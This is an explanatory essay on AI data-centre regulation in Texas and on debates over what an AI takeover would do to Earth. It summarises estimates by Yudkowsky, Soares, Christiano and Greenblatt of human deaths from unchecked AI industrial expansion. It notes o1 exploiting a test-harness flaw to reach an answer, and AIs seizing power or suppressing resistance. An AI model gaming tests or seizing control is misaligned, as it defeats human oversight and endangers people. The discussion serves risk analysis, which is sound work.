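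On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects. Companies had to disclose their owners, finances, power and water use, and plans to protect neighbours (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, with no fixed end date (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

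Texas's pause had gaps from the start. Cobler (2026), in *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*, reported that policy watchers doubted the audit would curb growth much. Critics said Abbott's measures missed most mid-size projects. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without a grid connection. Developers who did so using on-site gas generators could avoid the queue and still add to emissions. In October, campaigners noticed that the state was approving some construction permits despite the order, and the environmental regulator then shut down its automated filing system.

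Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Within two weeks, his office told the environmental regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the regulator resumed reviewing permits. The grid operator did not plan to report its full findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

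The audit did get companies to disclose information. Some data centres had ignored an earlier state survey of their power and water use, but when projects risked losing grid access, 93 per cent of 465 replied. If Texas publishes the answers in enough detail, they could fill some of the gaps that de Vries-Gao found in company reports. But the pause set no lasting limit on energy, water or emissions.

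Public opposition had a clearer effect on politicians. Abbott had praised the industry a year earlier, but by July he was talking about "pushing back" against data centres near homes. In a May Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Hinojosa could probably extend the moratorium herself, but she would need the agreement of a Republican-controlled state senate to end the tax breaks. Companies could build in other states, so strict rules in Texas might move some of the damage instead of preventing it.

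### Limits that could apply more widely

The Exponential Roadmap Initiative, which works with companies on cutting emissions, has asked the largest cloud and AI companies to make three changes wherever they build (Falk and Gaffney, 2026, *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI Hyperscalers*). First, they should match their new electricity demand with additional clean power, ideally hour by hour and in the same region. Second, they should use resources more efficiently, report their full footprint, and give a date by which their emissions will start falling again. Third, they should prioritize uses of AI that could cut emissions on a very large scale.

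The demand that companies add new clean power would close a loophole, because a company that buys existing clean power may leave other customers with power from coal or gas. But Falk and Gaffney propose no penalties and set no common deadline. They say that voluntary leadership is "no longer sufficient", and they disclose that some of the companies are members of the initiative or work with it. A company that met the demands at its own expense would be in the same position as the country that kept its pollution limit when others did not.

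To address that problem, Creutzig, Denton and colleagues propose in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (The Lancet Planetary Health, 2026) that countries govern AI as a global commons. A commons is something that many people share and can ruin by overuse, such as a fishery. They would regulate data, energy and computing together, because each affects society, the environment and safety. If enough countries took part, companies would gain less by moving to places with weaker rules. Computing may be the easiest of the three to control, because few companies make the most advanced chips.

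O'Neill and colleagues would set the limits with the Doughnut, a ring-shaped diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner edge represents the minimum that people need, such as food and education, and its outer edge represents the planetary boundaries. The aim is to meet everyone's needs without crossing the outer edge. In a hypothetical illustration of AI's possible effects, health and education improve while employment and equality get worse. Land clearance and fertiliser pollution fall, but climate change and water use increase. The illustration shows why a benefit in one area shouldn't hide damage in another.

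O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth could learn to pursue growth even when it harms humanity. AI companies don't train their models to raise GDP, so this would more plausibly happen indirectly, as companies kept the systems that earned the most money. An economy that aimed only to produce enough could also fall behind one that kept growing, unless both accepted the same limits. They suggest developing AI through an international institution similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would reduce the rivalry if the leading countries joined.

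To stop rebound effects from cancelling efficiency gains, they recommend taxing environmental damage and capping resource use, including data centres' energy use. The choice between a tax and a cap matters more when growth is fast. Suppose a tax cuts energy use by 30 per cent and growth then continues as before. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would return to its old level after about 12 years. If it doubled every year, it would return in about six months, and the government would have to keep raising the tax. A cap would hold total energy use steady if governments could enforce it. But the profit from evading the cap would grow with demand, so governments would need inspectors and penalties in place before the fastest growth began.

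## What would happen to Earth after an AI takeover

No government could enforce a cap on energy use after an AI takeover, because AI systems would hold effectively all power. Whether Earth stayed habitable would depend on those systems' goals and on how much they would have to give up to spare the planet. Today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). An essay in Lawfare adds that nobody has settled whether future systems would succeed if they tried to take over. Most arguments about Earth's fate assume a successful takeover.

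### How machines could ruin Earth as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such AI would rearrange the world for its own purposes "and we die as a side effect".

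Their argument starts from the claim that more energy and matter help with almost any goal. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that people have no instinct to dig hundreds of metres into the ground, but they dig enormous pits because they want things made of metal. An AI that cared only about solving equations would likewise want chips and power stations.

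Some goals need little energy, but *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also in the supplement, argues that an AI would probably have many goals, and that a single one without a limit would make it want everything it could get. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more energy to check the colour and stop anyone from repainting the car.

Companies might also select for ambitious systems. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky writes that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. He cites a security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started the program itself and read out the answer. The test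 is good evidence that training can produce persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a system would seek unlimited energy, since o1 stopped once it had the answer.

An AI would use Earth's resources first because its mines, factories and power stations would already be there. Resources on other planets wouldn't protect Earth, since an AI could use both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how people treat chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wants chimpanzees to die out, and many people try to protect them, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want timber and farmland.

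Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) describes two ways an indifferent AI could take the energy that life depends on. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth. It could also burn the biosphere as fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. But all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release only about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days. An industry using 10,000 terawatts would use that much energy in a little over three weeks.

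Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrialisation are a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. His view fits the physics better because waste heat could make most of the planet unliveable long before anyone could enclose the Sun.

### The ending of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the aftermath of an AI takeover in a story about an AI called Sable. According to a review in The Spectator, Sable's small fusion generators copy themselves every hour. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the generators multiply until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, the oceans boil away as they are used as coolant, and the machines finally turn the planet's matter into more factories, solar panels and computers.

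Hourly copying is about 9,000 times as fast as the yearly doubling Binder calculates for automized industry with present technology. Starting from a single one-kilowatt generator, hourly doubling would produce 10,000 terawatts of generating capacity in less than two days if materials never ran short. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies speculative but say the story is their best guess about what physics allows.

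Boiling the oceans would take far more power than killing the people. Doing it in a year would require about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, nearly a thousand times the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight in that time. The oceans contain enough fusion fuel for this, but no one has designed machines that could burn it at anything like that rate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to develop. Even without them, ordinary factories that doubled every year could overheat the planet within about a decade.

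### What it would cost to spare people

An AI with no concern for people would have no reason to stop industrial growth. The main dispute is whether an AI that cared about them slightly would stop it, because keeping people alive might take almost none of its resources.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable enough for people to survive would slow expansion by about a month rather than a year, and would mean giving up between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually get. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would probably give up well under a billionth of those resources.

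The loss from delay is so small because both men assume the AI would go on to settle other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach of anything leaving Earth. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion of that region out of reach, and a five-year delay about one part in a billion.

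For comparison, Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers they will never meet and honouring gods most others don't believe in. He argues that if AI systems had preferences as varied as people's, even a faint wish to keep humans alive could be enough to justify using such a small share of their resources.

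The same loss is enormous in absolute terms. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a month's delay would lose roughly a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor wishes would easily spare enough for human survival, but one that compared humanity directly with what it could build from those stars might not, even if it preferred that people survive. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument assumes the first kind of AI. Many people behave that way, such as when they give a percentage of their income to charity, but nobody knows whether a superintelligent AI would.

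### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Yudkowsky objects that an AI wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because doing so would take little of its energy. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would give up that share of its energy. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money to a stranger just because he is rich.

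Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't buy Earth's sunlight from a superintelligent AI, which could probably produce more with it than they could offer in exchange. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but he replies that this assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were worth less than the cost of feeding them.

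Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the example, so a guess that such a rich man would spare something for others would have been right. One reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Another observed that people would only be asking to keep what they already had, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift.

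These replies weaken the example but not the main point. Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and an AI would spare Earth only if it valued something there. Yudkowsky says he was answering those who think the size of the solar system makes humanity safe even if AI doesn't care about people. He refutes that view but not Christiano's, which is that the AI must care a little and well might.

### Would AI systems care a little?

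Christiano expects AI systems to acquire their preferences in a messy way, as people do. An AI would have learned from human writing and worked with humans, so he finds it hard to be confident that it would not care about them at all. He puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 per cent, and criticises Soares for writing as though the chance were 99 per cent.

Greenblatt adds that other powerful beings might reward the AI for sparing people. The AI might meet aliens who cared about species like ours, or it might cooperate with beings it could never contact if each side could predict the other's behavior, an idea known as acausal trade. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but he would describe most such outcomes as death. These possible trades give little reason to expect the AI to preserve Earth, because aliens who arrived millions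 of years later could be satisfied with the records.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's slight concern for humans could produce many futures, but very few would contain free and healthy people because the concern would have to take exactly the right form. People who love nature might still rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that liked humans might similarly alter them to suit its other tastes. An AI that valued all living things equally might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

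These cases are meant as illustrations rather than predictions. They show that a faint preference could go wrong in many ways, which is a good reply to anyone who expects it to produce a pleasant future. They are less convincing as an argument that people would die, because leaving people alone is a simpler aim than making their lives go well. Training also doesn't pick preferences at random. Developers try to make their systems treat people decently, and even partial success might leave some reluctance to kill people.

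A reader of Greenblatt's post put the chance that an AI that seized power would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He reasoned that if developers had managed to instil real concern for people, the AI probably wouldn't have seized power. That is a serious point, but he treats concern as nearly all or nothing. An AI may care too little about people to refrain from seizing power, yet enough to refuse to kill them.

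### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt describes three kinds of AI that might let people die despite some wish to keep them alive. One is an impatient AI, which would value resources now much more than resources later. If it discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as some investors do, a month's delay would make it lose 0.4 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, millions of times more than a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt thinks impatience also makes takeover less likely, since such an AI would gain less from distant galaxies and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

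Several AIs might also race one another if they couldn't agree to limit their growth. The danger depends on how quickly they grow. If their industries doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month to protect people would end up about 6 per cent smaller than a rival that didn't. If they doubled every week, the rival would be nearly twenty times as large. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead too quickly for a long struggle, while others expect rival AIs to agree to divide the resources. Such an agreement would remove the pressure to hurry, though the AIs might still leave people out of it.

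Finally, an AI might have a slight wish to save people but never act on it. People and organisations neglect tiny priorities all the time, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention to arrange. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle them better, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25 and 50 per cent

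Greenblatt's estimates are all conditional on takeover. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive, and at first a 20 per cent chance that this wouldn't be enough. He lowers the 20 to about 15 because some AIs might care a great deal more. The chance that concern exists and suffices is then:

*0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72*

That leaves about 28 per cent. Greenblatt lowers this to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He thinks everyone would die in 15 of those 25 cases. He then considers two other causes of death.

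| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | no figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so the exact total would be slightly lower, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that an average of 35 per cent of people die. Expected deaths are therefore:

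*25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%*

He rounds this to 50 per cent. The figure is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of his extinction estimate, so damage to the human habitat is the largest single danger to survival in his analysis. This result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the AI has some concern for humans. If that chance is only 10 to 15 per cent, as the sceptical reader believes, the chance that the AI has enough concern to prevent the harm falls to about 10 per cent, and industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in roughly nine out of ten takeovers.

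None of these inputs comes from a measurement. Greenblatt describes the post as "pretty low-effort notes", and his earlier guesses were quite different. In a reply to Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people and a two in three chance that, if so, everyone would die, which implies about a 33 per cent chance of extinction. He later cut the 50 per cent figure to 20 per cent, then in September 2025 put the chance of extinction alone at 25 per cent.

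The estimated risk that people face now is Greenblatt's figures multiplied by the chance of a takeover. If that chance were 10 per cent, the chance of extinction through takeover would be 2.5 per cent, including 1.5 per cent from industrial expansion. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That estimate doesn't assume a takeover. Greenblatt's figures would give a 10 per cent chance of extinction from takeovers alone if the chance of a takeover were 40 per cent.

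Greenblatt doubts that the exact numbers should change what anyone does, since even survivors would lose control of the future. Christiano calls the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The researcher Carl Shulman, who broadly agrees with Christiano, thinks accuracy still matters because most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares overstating the danger to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

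### Would people resist?

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die merely as a side effect of machines destroying their habitat. He argues that they would fight desperately once they saw the destruction coming, and either they would win while they still could or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore expects a takeover to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner crashes, where deaths tend to be few or total because only a narrow range of impacts kills about half the passengers.

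Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill 89 per cent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent. He also doubts that a rogue AI would compare the resources it would give up by sparing people with those it could gain from distant galaxies. When current systems lapse into a confused or malicious persona, they often defy people, and he expects some future failures to be just as irrational.

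His argument about resistance is strongest if people notice the danger early. Warming would lag behind a fast expansion, so people would probably first notice factories spreading over farmland. By then, they might rely on the same machines for food and electricity. An AI that already held effectively all power could also stop an uprising without killing everyone. Shulman thinks it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using a trivial share of its resources.

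The airliner analogy is also loose, because a crash lasts seconds, while an industrial expansion could take years and reach some regions well before others. Greenblatt's average could come from a similar split, with almost no deaths in some cases and nearly total deaths in others, so he and Levin may disagree more about the average than about how deaths are distributed across cases. If Levin is right, though, many of the people Greenblatt expects to die from industrial expansion would die from violence instead, and environmental damage would do more to cause the war than to kill people directly.

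### Saving people without saving the planet

An AI that wanted people to survive wouldn't have to keep Earth habitable. Greenblatt thinks it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which he calls uploads. By his rough estimates, the AI would give up less to keep people alive if it preserved less of the original world.

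| What the AI keeps | Share of its eventual resources | What could happen to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| A living planet | probably less than a billionth | It stays habitable |
| People in shelters | less than for a living planet | It loses its oceans and wildlife |
| People as uploads only | about a trillionth, perhaps less | Machines take it apart |

Keeping people alive in shelters would take far less energy than preserving the biosphere. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. Growing everyone's food under lamps might take a hundred times as much, or 80 terawatts. That is four times humanity's present energy use, but only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight Earth receives. An AI that cared only about human survival would have little reason to leave the rest to forests and plankton.

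An AI might still value nature for its own sake, since conservation is a common theme in the human writing AI systems learn from. But Yudkowsky and Soares's point about distorted preferences applies here too, so it might preserve a few samples or a tidied-up version of wild nature instead of the whole biosphere.

Greenblatt's figures cover deaths, so they don't measure the chance that Earth would remain habitable. The chance that industry ruined the planet must be higher than his 15 per cent for extinction from industrial expansion, because it would also include cases in which some or all people survived in shelters. He gives no estimate for those cases. He counts uploading as death only if the person would object to it even after reflection, so by his definition an AI could upload everyone and dismantle the planet without causing any deaths.
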